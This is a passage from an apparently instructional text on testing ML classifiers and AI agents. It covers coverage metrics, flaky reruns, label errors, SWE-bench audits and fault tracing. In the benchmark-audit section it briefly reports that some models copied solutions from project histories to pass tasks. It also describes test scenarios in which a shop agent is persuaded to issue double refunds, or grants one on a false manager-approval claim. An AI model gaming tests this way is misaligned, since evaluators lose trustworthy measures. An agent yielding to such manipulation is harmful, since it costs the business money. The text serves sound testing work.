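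| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, read correctly | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Speed-limit sign, read correctly | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Foggy stop sign, misread | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Random noise | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

With a threshold of 0, the first two photographs activate three of the four neurons, so coverage is 75%. The foggy stop sign exposes a failure but activates no new neuron, so coverage stays at 75%. The noise image activates neuron 4 and raises coverage to 100%. The tester learns nothing from it about how the model reads signs, because it shows no sign and so has no right answer.

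Coverage also depends on the threshold. At 0.5, the noise image no longer counts and coverage stays at 75%. At 0.75, only neurons 1 and 2 count, and coverage is 50%. Coverage of real networks can be just as sensitive to the threshold. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, ran the standard CIFAR-10 test photographs through the ResNet20 network. Neuron coverage was 100% at a threshold of 0, 99% at 0.5 and 14% at 0.75.

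An inactive neuron doesn't necessarily mean there is a gap in the tests. Training sometimes leaves a neuron that no realistic input can activate, much as an old program may contain code that can never run. Testers may be able to reach 100% neuron coverage in such a network only by using unrealistic inputs.

### Searching for disagreement and new neurons

Pei and colleagues built a test generator, also called DeepXplore, around neuron coverage. It needs several networks that do the same job, and it starts from an input that they all classify in the same way, as class $c$. It picks one network $j$ and one neuron $n$ that no test has activated yet, then changes the input $x$ step by step to increase

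$$\sum_{k\ne j}F_k(x)[c]-\lambda_1F_j(x)[c]+\lambda_2f_n(x).$$

$F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to the original class, and $f_n(x)$ is the output of the chosen neuron. The first two terms push network $j$ towards a different answer while the others keep the original one. The last term pushes the search towards inputs that activate the unused neuron. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between the terms. This is a form of differential testing, so nobody has to label the new input, but it misses any error that all the networks share.

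The tester can also restrict the changes, for instance to lightening or darkening the whole picture. In one case, a steering network correctly turned left at a bend, but turned right towards the guard rail when the same picture was slightly darker. Across 15 networks trained on five data sets, DeepXplore took about a second on average to find an input that made the networks disagree.

Its inputs also achieved about 34% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs. This is unsurprising for a program designed to raise neuron coverage, and it doesn't show that the coverage term helped to find the errors. Pei and colleagues say that high neuron coverage alone may not produce many errors. They included the coverage term to stop the search from repeatedly finding the same fault in different forms.

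### Ranges, boundaries and the most active neurons

A neuron that is merely on or off hides a lot of variation. Ma and colleagues therefore run the training data through the network first and record the lowest and highest output of each neuron. They divide this range into $k$ equal sections and count how many sections the tests reach. For the whole network, k-multisection coverage is

$$\mathrm{KMNC}(T,k)=\frac{\sum_{n\in N}(\text{sections of } n \text{ that } T \text{ reaches})}{k\,|N|}.$$

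Suppose that a neuron's output ran from 0 to 10 in training and that $k$ is 5. Tests that produce outputs of 1, 3 and 9 reach three of the five sections, or 60%. An output of 12 reaches none of them because it lies above the training range. Each neuron has two outer regions, one below its training range and one above, and boundary coverage is the share of these regions, across all neurons, that the tests reach. Strong activation coverage counts only the upper regions.

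Top-k coverage compares neurons within a layer, a group of neurons that work on the same stage of the calculation. A neuron counts as covered if at least one test makes it one of the $k$ most active in its layer. A related measure counts the different sets of most active neurons, called patterns, that the tests produce across all the layers.

Ma and colleagues tested these measures on five image classifiers. For LeNet-4, a small network that reads handwritten digits, they took the 10,000 standard test images and added 10,000 adversarial versions of them. K-multisection coverage, with 10,000 sections per neuron, rose from 39.7% to 52.3%, and boundary coverage rose from 9.1% to 16.2%. They concluded that higher coverage potentially indicates a better chance of finding defects.

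The comparison doesn't establish this, because the enlarged set was twice the size of the original. Coverage can never fall when a tester adds inputs, and 10,000 more ordinary digits would probably have raised it as well. The pattern count shows the problem most clearly. On ResNet-50, a much larger network, 5,000 photographs produced 4,999 patterns, and adding 5,000 adversarial versions brought the count to 9,998. Almost every image had its own pattern, so the count measured little more than the number of images.

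### Conditions and decisions

Aircraft software has to meet a stricter criterion than running every line. Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, the shoe shop might use an ordinary program that approves a return if the customer is in time or a manager has agreed, and the shoes are unworn. Four tests are enough:

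| In time | Manager agreed | Unworn | Return approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second and third tests differ only in whether the customer is in time, and the outcome changes. The outcome also changes between the third and fourth, which differ only in whether the manager agrees, and between the first and fourth, which differ only in the state of the shoes.

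*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) adapts this to networks by treating each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as the conditions. Its sign-sign criterion requires a pair of inputs such that, when one is replaced by the other, one neuron switches on or off, no other neuron in its layer switches, and a chosen neuron in the next layer switches too. Two further criteria replace one of the switches with a large enough change in value, and a fourth replaces both.

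These criteria are much harder to meet than neuron coverage. Two adjacent layers of 100 neurons each give 10,000 pairs to cover. Sun and colleagues point out that a few training inputs can bring neuron coverage to 100%. They generated tests for ten digit classifiers and covered 87% to 100% of the sign-sign pairs. Of the input pairs they generated, 6% to 19% were adversarial, meaning that the two images were close together but received different labels.

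A condition in the shop's program that never affects the outcome is probably a mistake, and a programmer can read the line and see why. However, nobody wrote the conditions inside a network, so there is no line to read when a neuron never affects its neighbour. Scores also vary widely between similar networks. When Usman and colleagues ran the standard digit images through LeNet-1 and LeNet-4, sign-sign coverage was 6% on one and 44% on the other.

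### Surprise

Kim and colleagues took a different approach in 2019 and measured how unlike the training data each test is. They called the measure surprise adequacy. One version estimates how likely the neurons' outputs would be among those that the training data produce. The other uses the distance between the two sets of outputs. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, give the formula that turns these scores into a coverage figure. The tester chooses an upper limit $u$, divides the scores from 0 to $u$ into $n$ equal ranges, and calculates the share that the tests reach:

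$$\mathrm{SC}(T)=\frac{1}{n}\,\Big|\Big\{i:\ \mathrm{SA}(x)\in\big(\tfrac{u(i-1)}{n},\tfrac{ui}{n}\big]\ \text{for some}\ x\in T\Big\}\Big|.$$

A test set with high surprise coverage contains inputs that range from familiar to strange. This is a sensible goal, and it is easier to explain than a count of neurons. But pure noise is also very surprising, so the tester still has to check that the strangest inputs are valid. The limit $u$ can exclude the most extreme inputs, though it may also exclude valid ones, such as a sign in dense fog.

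### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically altered inputs. Testers can use coverage to select which altered inputs to alter again. Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, describe two early tools for neural networks, TensorFuzz and DeepHunter, which work similarly.

The software keeps a pool of inputs, which at first contains only the seeds. It picks one, alters it and runs the network on the result. If the network fails, the software reports the failure. Otherwise, it puts the altered input in the pool if that input adds coverage, and discards it if not. Then it repeats the process.

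Suppose the seed is a clear photograph of a stop sign. The software brightens it, and the classifier still labels it "stop". A search that looked only for failures would discard the brighter image, but a coverage-guided search keeps it if it reaches a new section of some neuron's range, and may later rotate it. The classifier might classify the sign correctly after either change alone but fail after both.

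TensorFuzz alters images only by adding random noise. It stores the neuron outputs for each input instead of calculating a coverage percentage, and counts a new input as adding coverage if its outputs are far enough from all the stored ones. It is also more likely to select inputs that were added to the pool recently. DeepHunter uses neuron coverage and the DeepGauge measures, and alters images in more ways. It checks that each altered image would still show the same thing to a person, because changes accumulate from round to round and could otherwise make the image unrecognizable.

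The loop is sound if inputs that add coverage help find failures. In ordinary programs they often do, because an input that reaches a new branch runs instructions that no earlier test has run. Researchers have had to test whether the same holds for neural networks.

### Does coverage predict robustness?

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 25 image classifiers on MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 photographs. They attacked each one with three methods and retrained it on the results of each attack, giving 100 models in all. The project took more than 6,100 GPU hours.

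One study compared eight coverage criteria with two measures of robustness: the CLEVER score and the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a network's output can change. It used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. Neuron coverage and CLEVER had correlations between −0.16 and −0.29. If there are no ties, the model with higher neuron coverage had the better CLEVER score in only about 36% to 42% of pairs. Neuron coverage had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. The only positive result was a weak correlation between strong activation coverage and CLEVER on the CIFAR-10 models.

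This part of the study is weaker evidence against coverage than it seems. Dong and colleagues ran the same test images through every model, so the differences in coverage came from the models, not the quality of the tests. A tester instead wants to know whether a test set with higher coverage is a better test of a given model. The two robustness measures are also imperfect, and errors in them would push the correlations towards zero.

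The second comparison, which is closer to what a tester does, measured how much the adversarial inputs raised coverage and how much more robust each model became after retraining on such inputs. Larger rises in coverage did not go with larger gains in robustness for any criterion. The only significant correlation, for top-k coverage on CIFAR-10, was negative.

According to Pavlitskaya and colleagues, Li and colleagues (2019) found no correlation between the number of misclassified natural images in a test set and its coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) found that a search produced fewer test inputs when it took neuron coverage into account. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) report in *NPC* that the same study found no positive correlation between neuron coverage and finding defects, how natural the inputs looked, or how evenly the network's answers were spread over the classes. Yan and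 colleagues (2020) found that higher coverage doesn't necessarily lead to a better model. Both 2020 studies used only MNIST and CIFAR images.

Pavlitskaya and colleagues therefore tried a more realistic task, finding people in photographs of crowds. They trained a detector called YOLOv3 on 10,000 images and set 5,000 others aside for finding faults. They altered these images and kept those on which the detector's score fell to 60% of its original value or less (30% in some runs). In most runs, an image also had to raise coverage to be kept. They then retrained the detector with the images they had kept and measured the improvement over the original detector:

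| Images used for retraining | Tested on | Improvement with coverage condition | Improvement without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural changes | Adversarial images | 60.3% | 63.5% |
| Natural changes | Corrupted images | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| Adversarial changes | Adversarial images | 63.5% | 67.2% |
| Adversarial changes | Corrupted images | 35.9% | 36.4% |

Retraining helped a great deal, but the coverage condition added nothing. The table doesn't show that the condition does harm, because each figure in the last column is the average of only two detectors, and the 63.5% averages scores of 58% and 69%. The condition also rejects some images that would otherwise qualify, so it may have left fewer images for retraining.

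In the same study, with a threshold of 0.25, ordinary test photographs activated 64.8% of the detector's neurons and corrupted versions activated 63.7%. But the detector's score fell from 43% on the ordinary photographs to 25% on the corrupted ones. A tester who looked only at neuron coverage would have concluded that the corrupted photographs added little to the test.

### The defenders' replies

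One reply is that neuron coverage was too crude and that better criteria would work. Xie and colleagues argue that a criterion should reflect how the network reaches its decisions. For each training image, they trace the network's answer back through the layers to find the path of neurons that contributed most to it. Similar images of cats tend to share a path that differs from the one for dogs. The software groups similar paths together, and a test adds coverage if it follows a different path from the training images or activates the neurons along a path at different strengths.

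When Xie and colleagues blanked out the neurons on these paths, the networks' answers changed in 98.9% of cases on average. The paths clearly matter to the decisions, though blanking out the most influential neurons would change almost any network's answers. Stronger evidence is that path coverage could distinguish test sets of the same size that contained different numbers of natural errors, which earlier criteria had failed to do in Li and colleagues' experiment. Path coverage may therefore be a better measure of how varied a test set is, which is a more modest claim than the one Dong and colleagues examined, that coverage predicts robustness.

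Another reply is to aim at robustness directly. Dong and colleagues recommend choosing test cases that will help improve the model afterwards. *RobOT* (2021) notes that most earlier work relied on neuron coverage or its variants, and pursues this aim through "robustness-oriented testing". This is a reasonable goal for a developer who will retrain the model, but it gives up the original purpose of coverage, because even the set of inputs that most improves the model may contain no night scenes.

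Feng and colleagues also set coverage aside when deciding which tests people should label first. They rank inputs by how evenly the network spreads its probabilities over the classes, using Gini impurity, which is $1-\sum_i p_i^2$. An input with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.5, and one with 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.18, so people label the first one earlier. In their experiments, this ordering found errors sooner than orderings based on coverage. Top-k coverage was especially unhelpful because about 1% of the tests reached the whole set's maximum coverage, which left no way to rank the rest. The drawback of ranking by uncertainty is that people label the network's high-confidence errors last.

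### Covering the domain of use

Coverage is more useful when the list of things to cover contains conditions in the world instead of neurons in the network, because a tester can photograph a missing condition. Suppose the carmaker's description of its domain of use distinguishes four kinds of weather, three levels of light and three distances, which gives 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations. If the test set contains no sign photographed in snow at night from far away, the tester knows which photographs to add.

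With more attributes, the number of combinations soon gets out of hand. Ten attributes with three values each have 59,049. Testers of ordinary software often settle for covering every pair of values, on the assumption that most failures depend on only one or two conditions. In the road-sign example there are 12 pairs of weather and light, 12 of weather and distance, and 9 of light and distance, or 33 in all. Each test covers three pairs at once, and these 12 tests cover them all:

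| Weather | Day | Dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Near | Middle | Far |
| Rain | Middle | Far | Near |
| Fog | Far | Near | Middle |
| Snow | Near | Middle | Far |

At least 12 tests are needed, because weather and light alone make 12 pairs of values and each test covers only one of them. For the ten attributes, about 15 well-chosen tests can cover all 405 pairs.

The 12 tests give 100% coverage of pairs but only 33% coverage of combinations, so a report has to state which figure it gives. The tests include a sign in fog at night and a distant sign in fog, but not a distant sign in fog at night. If the classifier fails only when all three conditions occur together, these tests will miss the failure. The carmaker should add such combinations by hand where it has reason to worry about them, and remove impossible ones, such as low sun at midnight, from the list.

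Covering all 36 combinations with one photograph each also proves very little about their error rates. By the rule of three, claiming an error rate below 1% for every combination would take about 300 photographs for each, with no failures, or 10,800 in all.

Researchers have applied the same mathematics to neurons. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) mentions an exploratory study that covers combinations of activations within a layer. The earlier difficulty remains, because the tester can't tell from a missing combination what kind of photograph to look for.

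Manifold-based coverage is a compromise for domains that are hard to describe in words. The tester takes the short list of numbers that a variational autoencoder produces for each image, divides the range of each number into intervals, and counts how many cells contain a test. With two numbers and ten intervals each, there are 100 cells, and the model can generate an image for an empty one. With eight numbers there are 100 million cells, so the tester has to settle for covering pairs again or use wider intervals. The cells also depend on the model's training data. If that data has no night scenes, the cells may not represent them, and the tests can reach 100% coverage without including any.

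### Assistants and agents

The shoe shop can't calculate neuron coverage if it rents its language model from a supplier, because it sees only the replies. It can still list conditions, which for customer questions might be the topic, the writing style, the language, and whether the question comes at the start of a conversation or after 20 messages. The question's place in the conversation is easy to forget when the tests come from a template that produces single questions.

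The order of an agent's actions matters as well. Ma and colleagues mention state and transition coverage among the established criteria for ordinary software, and the shop can apply the same idea to its agent. Suppose the agent can look up an order, check the returns policy, issue a refund and send an email. A test set that uses all four tools covers every tool. But there are 16 possible pairs of consecutive actions, counting repeats, and the tests may never have produced two refunds in a row. The shop would then not know whether the agent can be persuaded to pay a customer twice, or whether the payment software would stop it.

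An agent chooses its own actions, so the tester can't run the missing pair directly. The tester can set up a situation that could prompt it, for instance by making the first refund return an error message although the money has gone out. If the agent never issues a second refund after many attempts, the pair stays uncovered, which may mean that the agent correctly avoids paying twice. The tester should record the attempts so that nobody mistakes the gap for an oversight.

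### What to monitor

For most systems, a table of conditions is the best place to start. Each row should give the number of valid tests, the number of failures and the date of the last run. The counts matter because a single percentage hides the difference between a condition with one test and a condition with a thousand. Usman and colleagues' tool DNNCov similarly records, for neuron coverage, how many tests reach each item as well as whether any test does.

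Where possible, the tester should identify the conditions in each input by checking the input as well as the settings that produced it, because a program may have added "heavy rain" that is barely visible in the picture. Only valid inputs should count towards coverage. Otherwise, a batch of black images could make night driving appear covered.

A tester with access to the network can use neuron-based measures as a secondary check. Inputs that push many neurons outside their training range are worth inspecting by eye, since they may belong to a condition missing from the list. To find out whether a new generator adds variety, the tester should compare its output with the same number of ordinary inputs. If 5,000 generated images raise coverage from 70% to 80%, and 5,000 ordinary photographs raise it to 79%, the generator has added very little variety.

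Usman and colleagues also suggest that developers choosing between models for the same task could favour the one with higher coverage on most metrics. The results of Dong and colleagues give no reason to do so, and for neuron coverage they are slight evidence for choosing the model with lower coverage. The tester also has to recalculate neuron coverage for each new version of a model, because retraining changes what each neuron responds to. The list of conditions stays valid after retraining, although the tester has to run the tests again.

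A coverage target can also discourage people from improving the list. Suppose the carmaker has covered all 33 pairs when its drivers report that the car misses signs crusted with road salt. Adding salt as a fifth condition alongside the four kinds of weather creates six new pairs, so coverage falls from 100% to 85%. The tests are no worse, and the carmaker now knows about a gap that was missing from the old figure. But if a manager rewards a rising percentage, the team has a reason to leave salt off the list.

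## Deciding whether a failed test shows a defect

In the carmaker's fog test, the classifier misread 110 of the 1,000 foggy photographs. Each failure could come from a defect in the classifier, a wrong label, or fog that hid the sign completely. With an assistant or an agent, a failure may also be an unlucky run. The tester should rule out the other explanations, starting with the quickest to check, before anyone spends weeks looking for a defect.

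### Rerunning the failures

The classifier always gives the same answer to the same photograph. If a rerun gives a different answer, the tester should suspect the software around the classifier, such as a program that loaded the wrong file.

Assistants need more reruns, and the tester should judge each failed question by its new runs alone, leaving out the original failure. Suppose the shoe shop asks its assistant 1,000 questions once each, and the assistant has a 5% chance of getting each one wrong. About 50 questions will fail, even though none is harder than the rest. If the tester reruns those 50 once each, only two or three will fail again.

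Ten failures in ten new runs indicate a stable failure that a developer can study. Ten passes are less conclusive, because a question that fails 20% of the time has about an 11% chance of passing ten times in a row. An intermittent failure like this can be a real defect, since it would affect one customer in five.

Agents vary even more, because an early difference changes the steps that follow. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models with two kinds of supporting software on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. They ran each set-up ten times. The best and worst runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and runs still varied at temperature zero.

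They recommend two measures besides the average. If task $i$ succeeds in $c_i$ of $m$ runs, then over $N$ tasks

$$\text{pass@}k=\frac1N\sum_{i}\left[1-\frac{\binom{m-c_i}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}\right],\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k=\frac1N\sum_{i}\frac{\binom{c_i}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}.$$

Pass@$k$ estimates how often at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^$k$ estimates how often all of them do. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for programming, solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run with one kind of supporting software. Its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%, so five attempts at a task would give a mixture of successes and failures about 37% of the time. A single failed run is therefore weak evidence that the model can't do a task.

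Overall scores can't replace reruns of individual cases. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026), a study of language models that refine a whole passage at once, found settings that produced the same overall score but different answers to the same inputs. The tester also has to restore the starting conditions before each rerun. If an agent issued a refund in the first run, the tester has to undo it before the second.

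### Bad labels collect among the failures

A small share of wrong labels can account for a large share of failures. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 photographs of signs have wrong labels and that a classifier reads 90% of signs correctly. It misreads about 95 of the 950 correctly labelled photographs. The test also counts nearly all of the other 50 as failures, usually because the classifier gives the true answer and the label doesn't match. Wrong labels therefore cause about a third of the recorded failures. If the classifier reads 98% of signs correctly, they cause about 70%.

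Error rates of this size do occur. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) compares original and corrected labels for 30,908 ImageNet records and finds that 8.09% differ. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that image benchmarks built from pictures that models get wrong have higher rates of label errors.

Language benchmarks have the same problem. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical method from educational testing to flag suspicious questions. Of the flagged questions, 81% had a wrong or subjective answer, compared with 3% of the others. The causes included mechanical labelling rules, errors copied from older data sets and questions with no single defensible answer.

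In a test that compares clear and foggy copies, a wrong label usually makes both copies count as failures. This lowers both accuracies but leaves the drop between them roughly unchanged. Of the carmaker's 110 failures, 40 were also failures in clear weather, so these are the first to check for wrong labels. The ten photographs that the classifier apparently got right only in fog are also worth checking, because fog may have changed a correct answer into an incorrect one that matched a wrong label.

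### OpenAI's audits of two programming benchmarks

Test oracles written as code can be as faulty as labels. Each SWE-bench task comes from a problem that developers fixed in a real software project. The model has to write its own fix, and hidden tests check whether it works. For SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version, engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks and kept 500.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks. These were the tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious flaws:

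| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details that a correct fix doesn't need | 35.5% |
| Tests check functions that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a model that fixes the problem but gives the function a different name fails. In another, the tests cover three problems, but the description covers only one.

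The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the other 362 could contain more. OpenAI also found passes that looked suspicious. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in its reasoning for one of them, it recalled a detail from the software's release notes that wasn't in the task description.

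OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro Public* page lists 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public. The audit, reported in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, covers only the public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the 731. Engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated the true share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

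The engineers formed a view of each task before they saw the automatic analysis, which is good practice. But they reviewed only flagged tasks, so they had reason to expect faults. Some of the 445 unflagged tasks may also be broken.

A company that sells models has an interest in blaming the test when its models fail. In this case, an outside source also faults the tests. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done partly with analyses by Anthropic's Claude. The most common problem it reports is lenient tests, which barely check the required function. One of the tests applies an "is not one of" operator to the number 3 and a list that doesn't contain 3, and wrongly expects "false".

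Lenient tests let bad solutions pass, so a tester who reviews only failures will rarely find these tests. In OpenAI's audit, the engineers judged lenient tests to be the main flaw in 9.4% of the public tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

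### The fog test again

The first fog calculation didn't show whether the drop was under 7 points. It also assumed that every foggy sign was readable, and studies of generated images suggest that testers shouldn't assume this. The carmaker now has reviewers look at all 1,000 foggy photographs in random order, without seeing the labels or the classifier's answers. For each photograph, they either name the sign or mark it unreadable.

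They find 20 unreadable signs. The classifier had read all 20 correctly in the clear photographs. In fog it failed on 12 and got 8 right, perhaps by luck or from traces that people can't see. The carmaker removes all 20:

| | All photographs | Readable photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,000 | 980 |
| Right when clear | 950 | 930 |
| Right in fog | 890 | 882 |
| Right when clear, wrong in fog | 70 | 58 |
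| Wrong when clear, right in fog | 10 | 10 |
| Drop | 6.0 points | 4.9 points |
| 95% interval | 4.3 to 7.7 | 3.3 to 6.5 |

The calculation is the same as before, with the new counts:

$$\text{drop}=\frac{58-10}{980}\approx0.049,\qquad \mathrm{SE}\approx\sqrt{\frac{1}{980}\left[\frac{68}{980}-\left(\frac{48}{980}\right)^2\right]}\approx0.0083.$$

The whole interval now lies below 7 points, so the classifier meets the pass mark. Its clear-weather accuracy is 94.9%, still above the 93% minimum.

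The claim is now narrower, though, because it covers only signs that a person can read in the specified fog. If real fog of that density also hides 2% of signs, the car needs some other way to cope with them. The carmaker should also have planned the review before the test, because ordering one only after a disappointing result gives the company a second chance to pass, even if the reviewers are impartial.

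### Why reviewing only the failures biases the result

Reviewing only the 110 failures would have been much quicker. In this example the drop would have been almost the same, at 48 of 988, because the eight unreadable signs that the classifier got right add nothing to it. But that holds only if the reviewers make no mistakes.

Suppose instead that every sign was readable and that careless reviewers reject one photograph in five at random. If they review all 1,000, they remove about 14 of the 70 new errors and 2 of the 10 corrections. The drop is then 48 of 800, which is still 6.0 points. If they review only the 110 failures, they remove the same 14 errors but none of the corrections. The drop falls to 46 of 978, or 4.7 points, and the top of the interval falls to 6.3, so the classifier passes only because of the reviewers' mistakes.

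Knowing the result can also influence the reviewers. Someone who knows that the classifier failed on a murky photograph can easily blame the failure on the photograph. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a paper on checking labels that AI systems assign to data such as job advertisements, recommends blind audits because seeing the outcome changes how readers code the data.

Medical researchers have encountered the same bias in discrepancy analysis, where they compare a new diagnostic test with an imperfect older one and retest only the patients on whom the two disagree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, says this method is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased.

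If reviewing everything takes too much work, the tester can mix all 110 failures with a random 200 of the 890 passes and not tell the reviewers which are which. If the reviewers find 2 of those 200 passes unreadable, the tester can estimate that about 9 of the 890 are. This estimate is rough, so the interval for the drop has to account for its uncertainty.

### Reducing a failure to its essentials

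Even when a failure passes these checks, the input that caused it may contain much that is irrelevant. Delta debugging removes this material. It splits the input into parts and tests each part alone, then tests the input with each part removed. If a smaller version still fails, it continues from that version; otherwise, it splits the input more finely. It stops when removing any single element makes the failure disappear.

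Suppose the shop's assistant wrongly grants a refund after eight customer messages. The first four alone don't cause the failure, but the last four do. Neither half of those four causes it alone, so the software tries removing single messages and is able to drop the sixth and seventh. The failure still occurs with only the fifth message, in which the customer claims that a manager approved the return, and the eighth, which asks for the money, so a developer has two messages to study instead of eight. An even smaller input that the procedure didn't try, such as a single message that combines both, might also cause the failure.

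Delta debugging, the usual procedure for reducing a failing input, assumes that an input either always fails or never does. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, adapted it for systems that vary from run to run. Their software runs each smaller input repeatedly and accepts it only if it reproduces the same kind of failure with similar statistics. They tested it on a program that assigns lifts to passengers and on a small mobile robot in a simulator. The reduced inputs often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, probably because the removed parts had caused some of the variation.

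For the road signs, the tester can look for the thinnest fog that still causes the error, or blank out parts of the background. As with any altered input, the tester has to check that the reduced version is valid and that the expected answer still holds.

### Grouping failures that share a cause

The carmaker has 58 readable signs that the classifier misread only in fog, but they probably come from fewer than 58 defects. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* that many inputs similar to a failing one will fail because of the same defect, so finding more of them becomes less useful.

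The tester can group failures by the sign's type, its distance or the wrong answer given, then compare each group with the photographs that passed. Suppose 30 of the 58 errors involve speed-limit signs. If half the photographs show speed limits, that's about what one would expect. Another 14 errors involve temporary signs with yellow backgrounds, but the set contains only 40 of those. Fog causes a new error on 35% of yellow signs and on less than 5% of the others. The tester should confirm this pattern on new photographs of yellow signs, because a result picked from many may be due to chance.

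### Tracing the cause

A shared feature is a clue to the cause. The yellow signs could fail for several reasons, each with its own check:

| Possible source | What might have happened | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Few or no yellow signs in fog | Count them |
| Training labels | Labellers confused temporary and permanent signs | Relabel a random sample blind |
| Model | The network shrinks images until small symbols blur | Test larger versions of the same signs |
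| Preprocessing | The car's software swaps two colour channels | Load one file with the training code and the car's code, and compare the numbers |
| Surrounding software | A library update changed how images are resized | Rerun with the old version |

Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, offer a fuller checklist. They examined 1,059 bug reports, code changes and forum posts and interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners. From the 375 relevant cases they built a taxonomy of 92 specific fault types in five groups:

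- faults in the model's structure
- data of the wrong shape or format (tensors and inputs)
- training, the largest group, which includes preprocessing, labels and the quality of the data
- use of graphics processors
- misuse of a software framework's functions (the API group)

The most common fault was a missing preprocessing step, with 33 cases. Some of these faults crash the program, but others produce no error. One interviewee had loaded data with the channels in the wrong order, and the network ran anyway.

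Where researchers look affects which faults they find. Wrong training labels, which developers don't usually ask about online, came up 12 times in the interviews but only once in the public reports and posts. A shortage of training data came up 14 times in the interviews and never in the reports and posts.

*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026), a newer taxonomy for agents, sorts 385 faults from 40 software projects into 34 types. The leading causes were data in a format that the receiving software didn't expect (28.0%) and changes in other software that the agent depends on (21.9%). The same caution applies to these figures. The study drew on reported problems and merged code changes, mostly in frameworks for building agents, so it would naturally find more faults in code than in a model's judgement. The results are still a good reason to check the surrounding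 software early. For instance, Shah and colleagues often traced wrong time values to faulty date conversions. If the shop's agent accepts a late return, its model may have applied the 30-day rule correctly to the wrong date.

Published collections of faults are a poor guide to how often each cause occurs. In *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024) checked 305 faults against their original sources and found that only 47 met all the study's conditions for realism, such as using the same code and training data. They tried to reproduce 90 faults, with looser conditions for some, and succeeded with 49.

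A plausible cause still needs to be tested by experiment. If the training data has no yellow signs in fog, the carmaker can add some and retrain the model. It should also retrain a second copy with the same number of foggy signs in other colours. If both copies improve equally on yellow signs, the lack of yellow signs in fog wasn't the cause, and adding foggy signs of any colour would have helped.

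### Retesting after a repair

The repair should match the cause. If a test label is wrong, it needs correcting, and the tester then has to rescore every system tested with it. A swapped colour channel needs a change to the code. If there was too little training data, developers usually collect or generate more and retrain the system, so the tester has to rerun all the tests, including those that passed.

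Old failures are worth keeping as a separate set to run on every new version, in case a defect returns. They shouldn't go into the random sample that measures the drop. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, expect the measured performance of a component, such as a stop-sign recognizer, to fall at first when developers add test data chosen to expose its weaknesses. A lower score on the enlarged set doesn't mean the system has become worse.

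Ghamizi and colleagues' workflow includes a final evaluation on an independent test set whose data matches what the system will receive in use. For the carmaker, this means new photographs from places that appear in neither the training data nor the earlier tests. If the carmaker repairs the classifier several times and keeps the version that does best on those photographs, it needs another new set for the final result.

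Repeating the old test after retraining on its failures can overstate the improvement. Suppose the carmaker adds the 58 misread photographs to the training data, and the new classifier gets 54 of them right. If its other answers stay the same, the old test now shows 4 new errors in fog and 10 corrections. The drop becomes −0.6 points, as if the classifier read signs better in fog than in clear weather. On 1,000 new photographs, fog causes 55 new errors and 11 corrections, a drop of 4.4 points. The classifier has memorized 54 photographs and may be hardly any better at reading signs in fog.

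## Documenting defects and unexpected model behaviour

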